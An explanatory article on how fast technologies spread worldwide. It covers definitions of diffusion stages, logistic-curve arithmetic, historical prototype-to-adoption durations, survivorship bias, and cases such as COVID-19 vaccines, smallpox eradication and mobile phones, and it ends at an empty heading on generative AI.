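# Forecasts of planet-wide technology deployment within ten to twenty years

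## What does a forecast of planet-wide deployment claim?

A forecast of planet-wide deployment claims that by some year, often ten to twenty years ahead, people across most of the world will routinely use a technology, or one system will serve or affect the whole planet. Engineers, company founders and climate modellers make such forecasts about electricity supply, driverless cars, reflective particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere to cool the climate, data centres in orbit and mass-produced robots. Economists and historians have studied for decades how fast inventions spread, and much of their disagreement comes from using different definitions. Two people can both say "twenty years" about the same machine and mean dates half a century apart, because one counts from the first laboratory test and the other from the first sale, or because one stops at a tenth of the market and the other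 at nine tenths.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A technology that succeeds passes through roughly these stages.

| Stage | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Invention and prototype | Someone tests a first working version, before any product goes on sale |
| Market introduction | The first sale, or the first commercial service |
| Formative phase | The early years of testing and small markets; some researchers start it before market introduction |
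| Take-off | The formative phase ends and sustained fast growth starts |
| Widespread commercialisation | The number in use first reaches 20% of its eventual peak |
| Saturation | The number in use stops rising |

The boundaries are less definite than a table makes them look. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced thirteen technologies from invention into wide use. They found no agreed numerical definition of invention, market introduction or widespread commercialisation, so they wrote their own. They set the threshold for widespread commercialisation at 20%, and concede that 15% or even 50% would have been defensible. The 20% threshold is lower than "widespread" suggests, since a technology that has just reached it still has four fifths of its growth to come.

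Solar electricity shows how much the start date of a technology's deployment depends on the definition used. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and was using silicon panels to power telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Gross and colleagues date the invention to 1954 but market introduction to 37 years later, when Germany got its first commercial solar plants feeding the grid.

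The formative phase is even harder to define. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, listed plausible markers for its start (first prototype, first commercial use, first sale in a continuing series) and its end (among them the steepest fall in cost, the peak in the number of firms, and adoption by 2.5% of potential users). Across the sixteen technologies they studied, the average formative phase lasted 22 years when measured from serial sales to 2.5% adoption, and 75 years when measured from the earliest marker to the latest. For wind power the two figures are 15 and 115 years, because the first wind generators date from the 1890s and serial sales in Denmark began almost a century later.

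At the end of those 22 years, 97.5% of potential users still do not have the technology. A forecast of deployment "within twenty years" counts from today, whatever stage the technology has reached. That may be a modest claim for a technology already past take-off, but for one that exists only as a prototype, the formative phase could take up the whole period.

### What gets counted

A new technology's share of sales rises much faster than its share of use. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, describe this lag for catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. Practically every new car had one within a year of American regulators requiring it. Converters then took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%, because people keep their old cars. Brazil's flexible-fuel cars,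 which burn ethanol or petrol, made up about 90% of new sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars a year later. A forecast date that is right for sales can therefore be a decade or more too early for use.

Geography matters at least as much. Gross and colleagues measured the spread of eleven of their thirteen technologies in a single leading country each, such as Denmark for wind or France for nuclear power. Spread across the whole world takes longer. Countries that start later learn from the pioneers and often deploy the technology faster once they start, though Grubler and colleagues point out that this knowledge shortens the local groundwork but doesn't eliminate it.

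Economists divide the remaining gap into the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, and intensity, which is how heavily the country uses the technology after that. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated both for 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that developing economies use a technology at about 53% of the intensity of rich ones on average. A technology can thus be present in every country and still be scarce in most of them. Their figures for fourth-generation mobile networks can overstate use, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

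### A product everywhere, or one system for everyone

Some technologies, such as cars and phones, spread across the planet one buyer at a time, in one country after another. Others need only one installation. The Global Positioning System covers the Earth with a few dozen satellites, but billions of receivers use it, so a forecast for the satellites would have been very different from a forecast for the receivers.

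How fast a technology that multiplies can spread depends heavily on how much else has to change. Grubler and colleagues found that diesel and electric locomotives, which replaced steam on existing track, took about twelve or thirteen years to go from 10% to 90% of the traffic in both the United States and the Soviet Union. The American railway network took 54 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its full extent, and all transport infrastructure together took about 80 in both countries. A robot that works in today's factories resembles the locomotives, while a driverless car that needed new roads would be closer to the network.

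This evidence applies poorly to a single system. Aerosol cooling, in which aircraft would release reflective particles at high altitude, has no population of buyers, so "20% of the eventual peak" has little meaning for it. A fleet flying from a handful of airfields could alter the climate of people who never agreed to it. The relevant period is the time from a decision to a working fleet of the planned size, which depends on hardware, money and permission and hardly at all on consumer demand. For orbital data centres, "planet-wide deployment" is ambiguous. One satellite could sell computing to customers on every continent while handling a negligible share of the world's computing, so a forecaster who names a year for "data centres in space" should say whether it refers to worldwide service or a substantial share of computing.

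### The arithmetic of an S-curve

The number of units in use usually traces an S-curve over time, slow at first, then fast, then level. The standard formula is the logistic:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number in use in year $t$, $K$ is the saturation level, $t_0$ is the year in which the number reaches half of $K$, and $b$ is the growth constant, which sets how steep the curve is. $N$ equals 10% of $K$ when the exponential term equals 9, which happens $\ln 9 / b$ years before the midpoint. By symmetry it equals 90% of $K$ the same number of years after. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes

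$$\frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}$$

years. A twenty-year rise needs a growth constant of about 0.22, and a ten-year rise needs 0.44.

Different thresholds on one curve give different durations. Going from 1% to 50% takes 4.60 divided by $b$, almost the same as going from 10% to 90%. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.19 divided by $b$, so a technology that takes twenty years to go from 10% to 90% takes 42 years by this measure. Grubler and colleagues complain that Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher who had collected cases of fast transitions, halved his durations by measuring to 25% of the market where older studies had measured to 50%. On the logistic formula, this change shortens the duration by only about a quarter if measurement starts at 1%, but the complaint about mixing thresholds is fair.

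Well before it reaches 10%, the S-curve is nearly exponential, so counting doublings is easier than fitting a curve. Suppose 10,000 units of a machine are in use today and the forecast is for 1 billion. That is a hundred-thousandfold increase, or 16.6 doublings, since $2^{16.6}$ is about 100,000. This takes about 17 years at one doubling a year and about 50 years at one doubling every three years. The slower pace is close to the 26% a year that Grubler and colleagues cite for new energy sources in their first two decades. To reach 1 billion in exactly twenty years, the number in use has to grow by 78% every year.

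A growth constant of 0.22 corresponds to an early doubling time of about 3.2 years. With that constant, a machine with 10,000 units in use and a saturation level of 1 billion would need 42 years to reach 10% of saturation and another 20 to reach 90%, or 62 in all. Reaching 90% in 20 years would require a constant near 0.69, about three times as large, and the rise from 10% to 90% would then take a little more than six years.

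The forecast is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the saturation level. If the saturation level is 2 billion instead of 1 billion, the machine reaches any given percentage of it about one doubling later. An error in the doubling time is repeated in each of the 16.6 doublings needed to reach a billion units. If the number in use doubles every eighteen months and the forecaster assumed twelve, the billionth unit comes more than eight years late.

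Real technologies also follow the formula only loosely. Fink and colleagues note that the logistic curve suits the share of people who have adopted a technology, but tends to fail once researchers count how much each adopter uses it. The saturation level is known for certain only after growth has stopped. For technologies that were still growing, Gross and colleagues had to treat the latest count as the peak, which they acknowledge may make those technologies appear to have spread faster than they did.

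### The inside view and the outside view

The formula turns a growth rate into a date, but the forecaster must first estimate the growth rate. Psychologists distinguish two ways to do this. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the project, such as its design, its plan and how the team intends to overcome obstacles. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of these details and looks at how long comparable projects took. These comparable cases are called the reference class, and how often or how fast something happened among them is the base rate.

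*Inside outside view*, an online entry on the subject, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a job each day and so expects to finish in five days. If the deadline is thirty days away and that person has finished every earlier job just before the deadline, the outside view gives an estimate of thirty days. In *How long does energy innovation take*, Rogan reports that some energy engineering students at University College Cork similarly underestimated how long a new way of generating electricity takes to get from idea to 20% of its market. They guessed eight to ten years, but the median for the four generating technologies that Gross and colleagues studied was 43 years.

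Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which made the distinction between inside and outside views well known, attributes over-optimism to the inside view because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. More analysis does not necessarily correct this. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) warn that a more detailed model or a longer list of barriers can make people more confident in a storyline when it should make them less confident.

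Critics of the outside view usually object that the future will differ from the past, because governments may push harder this time, costs may fall faster, and poorer countries may skip a generation of equipment. Jewell and Cherp answer that these forces were already at work in the historical cases, along with the vested interests and weak institutions that held them back, so a forecaster has to explain why the *combined* result will now be different. That seems right, but the outside view still has a real weakness, because its base rates depend on the choice of reference class. Jewell and Cherp describe one study that judged plans for hydrogen production against technologies as varied as nuclear weapons and high-speed railways, and another that judged carbon capture against the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power-station smoke.

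In an account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalled a project of his own for which a colleague had made a grim forecast by comparing the team with others. The forecast proved strikingly accurate, which Kahneman put down to luck. He claimed only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies and sometimes shows that the inside view is nowhere near it.

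### Prediction, feasibility and target

"A billion robots by 2045" could be a prediction that this will probably happen, a claim that it is feasible, or a target someone has set because they want or need the result by then. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts studies of the future along the same lines, by whether the reader needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a goal already set.

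Jewell and Cherp explain the first two with a woman called Anna and a lake. Anna will *probably* cross soon if she has a boat, can sail it, and needs something on the far shore. Crossing is *feasible* for her if she has the boat and is learning to sail, whether or not she ever goes. It is *plausible* if she would first have to get a boat and then learn. They define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", which requires evidence for the assumptions as well as consistency between them. Many engineers who argue for planet-wide systems show that the systems are plausible, then call them feasible. In an earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp argued that nobody can judge feasibility without saying feasible for whom. A government that commands its industry might be able to build at a rate that a start-up could not.

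Targets cause the most confusion, because backcasting, the technique for studying them, produces documents that look like forecasts. An analyst starts from the target date and works back to the steps needed to meet it. In many climate scenarios, for example, analysts start with a limit on warming and calculate how quickly wind power or carbon removal would have to grow to stay within it. Jewell, in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* (2026), objects that climate policy rests on scenarios in which technologies grow as fast as people need them to. Critics whom Jewell and Cherp cite go further, and argue that merely including large-scale carbon removal in the scenarios led readers to assume it could be built.

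One way to tell a prediction from a target is to see whether the date changes when the evidence does. Suppose a machine is forecast to reach a billion units in twenty years because its promoters assume the number will double every fourteen months or so, but it turns out to double every two years. Someone making a prediction will change the forecast from twenty years to 33, while someone with a target will keep the twenty years and raise the growth rate required in the years that remain.

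## How long have past technologies taken to go from prototype to wide use?

Successful technologies have usually taken three or four decades to go from a first working prototype to wide use in a leading country, and most other countries have followed later. Published averages and medians for this interval fall between 18 and 45 years. They differ mostly because researchers chose different start and end points and sampled different technologies.

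### From prototype to a fifth of the peak

Gross and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the time from prototype to wide use. They searched the research literature and kept the thirteen technologies for which they could date the prototype, market introduction and widespread commercialisation.

| Technology and market | Prototype | Market introduction | 20% of peak | Years from prototype | Years from market introduction |
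|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 | 15 |
| Cash machines and cards, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 | 15 |
| LED lamps, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 | over 14 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 | 8 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 | 15 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 | 16 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 | 27 |
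| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 | 21 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 | 18 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 | 18 |
| Combined-cycle gas power, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 | 5 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 | 18 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 | 46 |

The median is 32 years overall, 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products, and 43 for the four ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues suggest that power technologies spread slowly because existing stations last for decades and engineers need time to learn to build large units, but they concede that the reason is not clear from their data. The median was 27 years for products that replaced something people already used and 35.5 for products that had to create a market. This difference is weak evidence because the groups contain only five and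 four products, and two of the four market-creating products (cash machines and video recorders) took less than thirty years.

Some of the rows need careful interpretation. The car's 69 years seem far too long for a product that Americans bought by the million in the 1920s, and the result surprised Gross and colleagues too. It is so long because their definition ends the count when the fleet reaches a fifth of its peak size. The American fleet was still growing in 2014, when it stood at 258 million vehicles, and it did not reach a fifth of that until 1954. The same calculation done in 1954, with the 53 million vehicles then on the road as the peak, would have ended when the fleet passed about 10.6 million, well before the Second World War.

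The figure for LED lamps, by contrast, is too low. Gross and colleagues give 24 years, which is the time between the prototype in 1992 and the last data in 2016, when LEDs made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. The median of the other twelve technologies is 35.5 years. The median of all thirteen stays at 32 years only if LED lamps passed a fifth of their eventual peak by 2024.

### Counting from the first sale

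The median falls to 18 years if the count starts at market introduction instead of the first prototype. Of the twelve technologies that had reached the 20% threshold, nine did so within twenty years of market introduction, but only the LCD television did so within twenty years of its first prototype.

Technologies have rarely reached wide use within ten years from either starting point. The video recorder took eight years from its first sale. British gas power took five, but manufacturers had sold the first large plants in Japan and France in 1970, and Britain had no commercial one until 1990, partly because European rules restricted burning gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Gross and colleagues link the fast growth that followed to the liberalisation of Britain's electricity market. They add the fifteen restricted years when they calculate their medians, which makes the British figure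 20 years.

The stage between prototype and first sale also has a median of 18 years, and it varies more than the total suggests. It lasted five years for the LCD television and the compact fluorescent lamp, 26 years for cathode-ray television and 37 years for solar power. The two medians of 18 do not add up to 32 because the technology in the middle of each list is different. Someone looking at a new prototype cannot reliably tell which of these technologies it resembles.

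Even the date of the first sale involves judgement. Gross and colleagues start the car's market stage with Ford's Model T in 1908, although a history they cite dates the commercial start of the American car industry to 1900. Using the earlier date would lengthen that stage from 46 years to 54.

### The slow years before take-off

Bento and Wilson found an average formative phase of 22 years, while Gross and colleagues found that a typical technology took 18 years to go from market introduction to 20% of its peak. The difference comes largely from the samples. Bento and Wilson's sixteen technologies include the stationary steam engine, whose formative phase lasted 85 years. Without it, their average falls to just under 18 years. The results are consistent for the five technologies that appear in both studies.

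| Technology | Serial sales to 2.5% of potential users (Bento and Wilson) | Market introduction to 20% of peak (Gross and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 13 years | 21 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 16 years |
| Wind power | 15 years | 18 years |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 20 years | 27 years |
| Cars | 23 years | 46 years |

Except for cars, the formative phase took up most of the time needed to reach the later threshold. Mobile phones needed fourteen years to reach the first 2.5% of potential users and, on these figures, only about two more to reach a fifth of their peak. The two teams define the market differently, so the two-year gap is not exact, but someone who judged mobile phones by their first decade would have badly underestimated how quickly they would spread in the second.

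The durations vary widely even without the steam engine. The formative phase lasted four years for catalytic cracking (a way of making petrol from heavy oil), seven for jet aircraft, nine for coal power and 35 for electric bicycles. Bento and Wilson found that neither the size of a unit nor its initial cost explained the differences.

Agarwal and Bayus, in a 2002 study cited by Bento and Wilson, looked at thirty product innovations in the United States. On average, the products took 30 years to go from invention to commercialisation and another 14 before sales took off, so fast growth began only 44 years after invention. Products reached the market sooner in the record Gross and colleagues compiled, on average about 17 years after the prototype. The choice of invention date may account for part of the gap. Gross and colleagues start from the first laboratory prototype, and starting from the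 underlying idea or discovery instead adds years and sometimes decades.

Kramer and Haigh, two energy researchers, published a rule of thumb for the growth of energy sources in 2009. As Gross and colleagues report it, a new source grows by roughly 25% a year in its early decades until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. After that its growth becomes linear, adding about the same amount each year. At 25% a year, output grows tenfold in a little over ten years, so a source that supplies a thousandth of 1% today needs about 31 years to reach 1%. In the year it gets there, it adds about a fifth of a percentage point. If it keeps adding that much and total demand stays level, it will supply about 5% after another twenty years.

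Whole energy systems change even more slowly. Wilson and Grubler, cited by Gross and colleagues, found that clusters of new energy technologies took 80 to 130 years to become dominant worldwide. Those figures are for coal replacing wood, or oil and gas replacing coal, along with all the equipment that burns them, so they are a poor guide to how fast a single product spreads.

### From a tenth of the market to nine tenths

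The best evidence on growth after the 20% threshold comes from the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), in which Gregory Nemet of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Greene and colleagues compiled yearly adoption figures for the whole world and for individual countries. The first version covered 148 technologies in eleven categories, according to *Nemet's work informs discussions on scaling of carbon removal technologies* (2023), an article from the La Follette School of Public Affairs at Nemet's university. The team wanted to know whether machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air could spread as fast as climate plans require. They found that the necessary rates were at the high end of past experience, and that company announcements and government targets implied much faster growth than that.

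Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, used an expanded version with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept the roughly 1,750 that fitted closely. The median growth constant was 0.16, meaning that a technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a given country. At that pace, a technology that has just reached 20% of its ceiling needs another 22 years to reach 90%. Adding the 32 years from Gross and colleagues gives more than half a century from prototype to 90% of the ceiling in one country, though this sum is rough because the samples differ.

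The pace depends heavily on the kind of technology. The median growth constants that Greene and colleagues list correspond to about 17 years for digital technologies, 34 for appliances, 37 for transport and 55 for infrastructure. The figure for space and defence technologies is about 49 years, but it is based on only 23 series. Energy supply also takes about 17 years, compared with a 43-year median for power generation in the thirteen-technology sample. The two figures are compatible because the 17 years exclude the time before a technology reaches 10% of its ceiling, and power technologies spend decades in that period.

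Greene and colleagues tested whether a technology's characteristics could predict how fast it spreads. Small, cheap, simple, standardised and short-lived products spread faster, but no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Forecasters can use a technology's size, price and complexity to narrow the range of plausible durations, but most of the uncertainty remains.

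### Reaching other countries

Economists seldom know the year in which someone first used a tractor in Bolivia or a telephone in Ghana, so they infer it from the shape of later growth. The method comes from Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, who compared the growth of the same technology in different countries. The curves look much alike, except that they start later in some countries and run lower in others. In simplified form, the curve for one country is

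$$y(t) = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $y(t)$ is the logarithm of the amount in use or produced in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, $D$ is the adoption lag, and $\beta_1$ sets the height of the curve, which reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The last term rises steeply in the first years after the technology arrives and then flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The researchers adjust for national income and look for the value of $D$ that fits best.

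Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and got 42 years. Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), got 41 years from 31 technologies. The WIPO team built on the same historical database and method, so its similar result is weaker confirmation than an independent study would provide.

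The lags also vary widely around the average. In the WIPO estimates, a tenth of them are 7 years or shorter and a tenth are 81 years or longer. Mechanical cotton spindles took an average of 117 years to reach a country, telephones 51, cars 39, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. Differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation on their own, and differences between countries for about 28%.

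Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Their detailed estimates also show a fall, but the 15-year figure better describes technologies invented since 1950 than those invented since 2000. Weighted by the number of countries, the lags average about 55 years for the eighteen technologies invented before 1950 and about 17 for the thirteen invented since. The sample includes only two technologies from after 2000, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, which had lags of 7 and 2 years.

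Digital technologies had the shortest lags. Wind power took an average of 23 years to reach a country, electric cars 37 and solar power 56. The only technologies in the sample invented after 1990 are generations of mobile network, which operators could introduce to customers who already had phones. Fink and colleagues also date these networks from their commercial launch, but date solar power from the laboratory cell of 1954. The rapid spread of fourth-generation networks is therefore a weak precedent for a new kind of machine that is not yet on sale.

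Poorer countries use most technologies much less than richer ones do, even after those technologies arrive. Comin and Mestieri estimate that use in non-Western countries is 47% of the Western level. They also found that over two centuries the gap in arrival dates narrowed while the gap in intensity of use widened. The WIPO figure of 53% for developing economies appears to be an average over all countries in the sample, including rich ones. A regression by the same team that separates rich and developing economies gives 44%. For telephones and cars the average is below a third.

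Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough estimate for a typical country. Suppose a technology invented since 1950 arrives 17 years after its invention and starts at 1% of its eventual level there, and its growth then follows the HATCH median. It reaches a fifth of that level 20 years after arriving, or 37 years after its invention. With the 55-year lag of older technologies, the total is 75 years. The eventual level in a poor country may be less than half that in a rich one.

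### Technologies that never spread

All of these samples consist of technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues left out failures deliberately, Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had reached the mass market, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that public statistics favour products that sold. This is survivorship bias, and it changes what the numbers mean. A median of 32 years describes how long a technology takes *if* it eventually spreads. The probability that a new prototype will be in wide use within $t$ years is

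$$P(t) = s \times F(t)$$

where $s$ is the chance that it ever succeeds and $F(t)$ is the share of successful technologies that took $t$ years or less. If half of all prototypes succeeded, which is generous, the chance of wide use within 32 years would be about a quarter. Within twenty years it would be about 4%, because only one of the thirteen successes was that fast.

The record of successes is a fair comparison for a forecast that is explicitly conditional, such as "if this works, it will take about thirty years." An unconditional date also needs an estimate of $s$, even if the forecaster expects the technology to succeed, and none of these datasets can supply one.

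Until a technology spreads, a slow success is also hard to tell from a failure. Electric bicycles and wind generators existed in the 1890s but did not go into serial sale until almost a century later, so a 1950 survey of failed inventions could reasonably have included both. Leaving out technologies that looked dead at the time of a survey therefore removes some that would have turned out to be very slow, which makes the typical time from prototype to wide use look shorter.

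### Measurements from a leading country

Most of the durations Gross and colleagues report come from one early market, and the rest of the world can be far behind. Denmark's wind capacity passed 20% of its peak in 1997. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, had data up to 2008 but could fit a reliable S-curve only to Denmark's. Eleven years after Denmark passed that 20% mark, the data still could not be used to estimate reliably where wind power would level off worldwide.

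Wilson compared the first markets for nine energy technologies with the regions that adopted them later. Growth generally took less time in the later regions but tended to stop at a lower level, a pattern called Schmidt's law. The time growth took in Denmark or the United States may therefore overstate how long it takes in a country that starts later, and it leaves out the years that country waited before starting.

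Wilson also found that, among the nine technologies, those that grew to a larger total capacity relative to the size of the energy system took longer to do so. A planet-wide system is large, so the typical duration in a sample of mostly smaller successes is probably too short for it.

Two of the thirteen cases cover the whole world, and both were faster than the median. LCD televisions took 20 years to go from first prototype to wide use, and lithium-ion batteries took 27. Both spread quickly across several countries at once, in kinds of product that people already bought. Worldwide spread does not have to take longer than spread in one country, but a television depends far less on its surroundings than a power station or a driverless car does.

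### Why recent technologies look faster

Of the thirteen technologies, the seven with prototypes before 1960 have a median of 44 years to widespread commercialisation, and the six with later prototypes have a median of 25.5. Much of this difference could come from the sampling rather than from technologies now spreading faster. The data for LED lamps stop in 2016, and with that cut-off a technology first tested in 1988 can show at most 28 years. A later technology as slow as solar power, which took 55 years, would not yet have finished, so it could not have entered the sample as a completed success (a problem statisticians call truncation). All four power technologies are also in the older group, so the comparison is partly between power stations and consumer goods.

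HATCH has a similar problem. Greene and colleagues report that the typical time to grow from 10% to 90% fell from 44 years for the earliest technology in their data, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the latest, first sold in 2011. Few of their cases are modern. Of the series with a known date, half cover technologies first sold by 1887 and three quarters cover those first sold by 1936. The ceiling for a product launched in 2011 is a guess based on a short run of data. If growth pauses early, the fitted curve can set the ceiling too low and make growth look nearly complete, as it would have for the American car fleet in 1954. Wilson guarded against this by accepting a curve only when the data had reached 60% of the estimated ceiling.

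Estimates for old technologies can have the opposite error and make adoption look slower than it was. The WIPO method cannot date a country's adoption later than its first year of data, because the formula would then need the logarithm of a negative number. Data on electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype Fink and colleagues count from, and nearly all their estimates for electric cars fall between 33 and 40 years. For tractors, the median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years, which would mean that dozens of countries got their first tractors in 1961. The records much more likely start in that year, so lags of this kind are upper limits. Fink and colleagues also discard implausible or imprecise estimates, which leaves 57% of country-technology pairs overall and only 23 of 110 for second-generation mobile networks.

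Some of the acceleration is probably still real. Personal computers and mobile phones date from the early 1970s, so researchers have had decades to observe slow adopters, yet both reached the average country in 14 years, compared with 51 for the telephone. Late records alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

A forecaster has good evidence for expecting a new machine to spread through the world's markets faster than the telephone did, but much weaker evidence for expecting it to get from the laboratory to its first few per cent of users faster than earlier machines. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Several studies of consumer durables that they cite found no shortening of the time before market launch, although another found that products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner. The newer products in the thirteen-technology sample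 spent less time as prototypes, with a median of 8.5 years against 23 for the older ones, but that comparison has the same truncation and the same mixture of power stations and consumer goods.

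## Which technologies spread worldwide in under twenty years, and why?

Several technologies have spread across most of the world in under twenty years, counting from when their rapid growth began. The clearest cases are two vaccination campaigns, mobile phones after about 1990, and generative AI, the software that writes text and makes images on request. All of them drew on years or decades of earlier work, and most look slow if that work is counted.

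### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Britain's medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months later, on 2 December, and nurses began vaccinating the public on 8 December. Within a year about 56% of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Probably no other manufactured product has reached half of humanity so quickly. By the end of 2022 health services had given about 13 billion doses, or roughly 1.6 for every person alive.

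The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take up the mRNA produce a harmless piece of the virus, and the immune system responds to it. In 1990, researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mouse muscle and found that the cells made the encoded protein. Foreign mRNA also caused inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of its building blocks largely prevented this. Other teams developed fatty particles to carry the fragile molecule into cells, and American regulators approved the first medicine that used them in 2018. Research on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, identified the protein to target. Regulators first authorised an mRNA vaccine in 2020, thirty years after the mouse experiment.

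The eleven months were still exceptionally short. Companies overlapped trial stages normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start early. Widespread infection also sped up the testing. Pfizer's main trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, took less than four months to reach the 170 cases of the disease it needed for its final analysis.

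Almost half the Covid-19 vaccine doses given worldwide by October 2021 came from the Chinese manufacturers Sinovac and Sinopharm, which grow the virus and kill it, a method vaccine makers have used with other germs since the nineteenth century.

COVID-19 vaccines reached most of the world's population within a year, but after two years they had not reached most people in the poorest countries. At the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. A year later the low-income figure was still only about a quarter. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply, and by the time doses became plentiful, many poor countries lacked the staff and cold storage to deliver them, or faced weak demand.

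### Smallpox eradication

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was endemic in 31 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Just under eleven years later, in October 1977, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to fall ill with naturally acquired smallpox. The campaign used a vaccine whose ancestor Edward Jenner had tested in 1796. WHO's member states had voted for eradication in 1959, but the effort achieved little in its first eight years because it had so little money. Eradication took 18 years from that vote.

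Two newer inventions made the old vaccine easier to use. Manufacturers learned in the 1950s to freeze-dry it in bulk, so it survived for weeks in tropical heat. A two-pronged needle developed in the 1960s needed only about a quarter as much vaccine per person, and health workers could learn to use it in minutes.

The smallpox campaign also did not have to reach everyone. WHO had planned to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team short of vaccine traced each case and vaccinated the people around it, and the outbreak stopped although much of the population had no protection. This method became central to the campaign. It worked because smallpox produced an obvious rash, had no animal host and usually spread slowly enough for teams to get ahead of it.

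Other eradication campaigns also had proven tools and government money, but failed to meet their goals. WHO ran a global campaign against malaria from 1955 to 1969, relying mainly on the insecticide DDT, and abandoned it after mosquitoes became resistant and funding fell. In 1988 governments set out to eradicate polio by 2000. Wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, partly because most infections cause no symptoms, so health workers cannot trace them as they traced smallpox. The characteristics of smallpox mattered as much as the old vaccine in making a ten-year campaign possible.

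### Mobile phones

The first commercial mobile networks opened in Japan and the Nordic countries around 1980. Worldwide growth then followed this path. The latest figure is an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimate from Creamer Media's *Global number of internet users increases but the digital divide remains* (2026).

| Year | Mobile subscriptions worldwide | Average doubling time since the previous row |
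|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 11 million | – |
| 2000 | about 740 million | 1.6 years |
| 2010 | about 5.3 billion | 3.5 years |
| 2025 | 9.2 billion | 19 years |

Mobile phone subscriptions rose from about 12 to about 76 per hundred people between 2000 and 2010. If the peak is close to 9.2 billion subscriptions, the world reached a fifth of it around 2005. That was about 26 years after the first sales and 35 years after the 1970 prototype, so mobile phones took longer than twenty years from either starting point.

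Bento (2013), in *New Evidence in Technology Scaling Dynamics*, found that cumulative sales in the first markets took 22 years to reach 10% of their eventual total and another 17 to grow from 10% to 90%. Bento and Wilson's later figure of 14 years is shorter because they chose an earlier end point.

Mobile phone use took off in the 1990s, when a common digital standard let manufacturers sell the same handsets in many countries and prepaid cards let people without a bank account or credit record become customers. Poor countries could build mobile networks without first completing fixed ones, because a mast serves everyone within range without a wire to each home.

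Handsets also wear out or go out of fashion within a few years, so each improvement reaches users quickly. Grubler (2012), in *Grand Designs*, points out that new energy technologies usually have to wait for old equipment to reach the end of its life, and cites mobile phones as an exception because owners discard working ones. Bento found that small, short-lived technologies in general give manufacturers more units to experiment on and make buyers less likely to be stuck with an early version.

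Even so, mobile phone ownership remains far lower in the poorest countries. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) puts it at 53% of people aged ten and over in low-income economies.

### Generative AI

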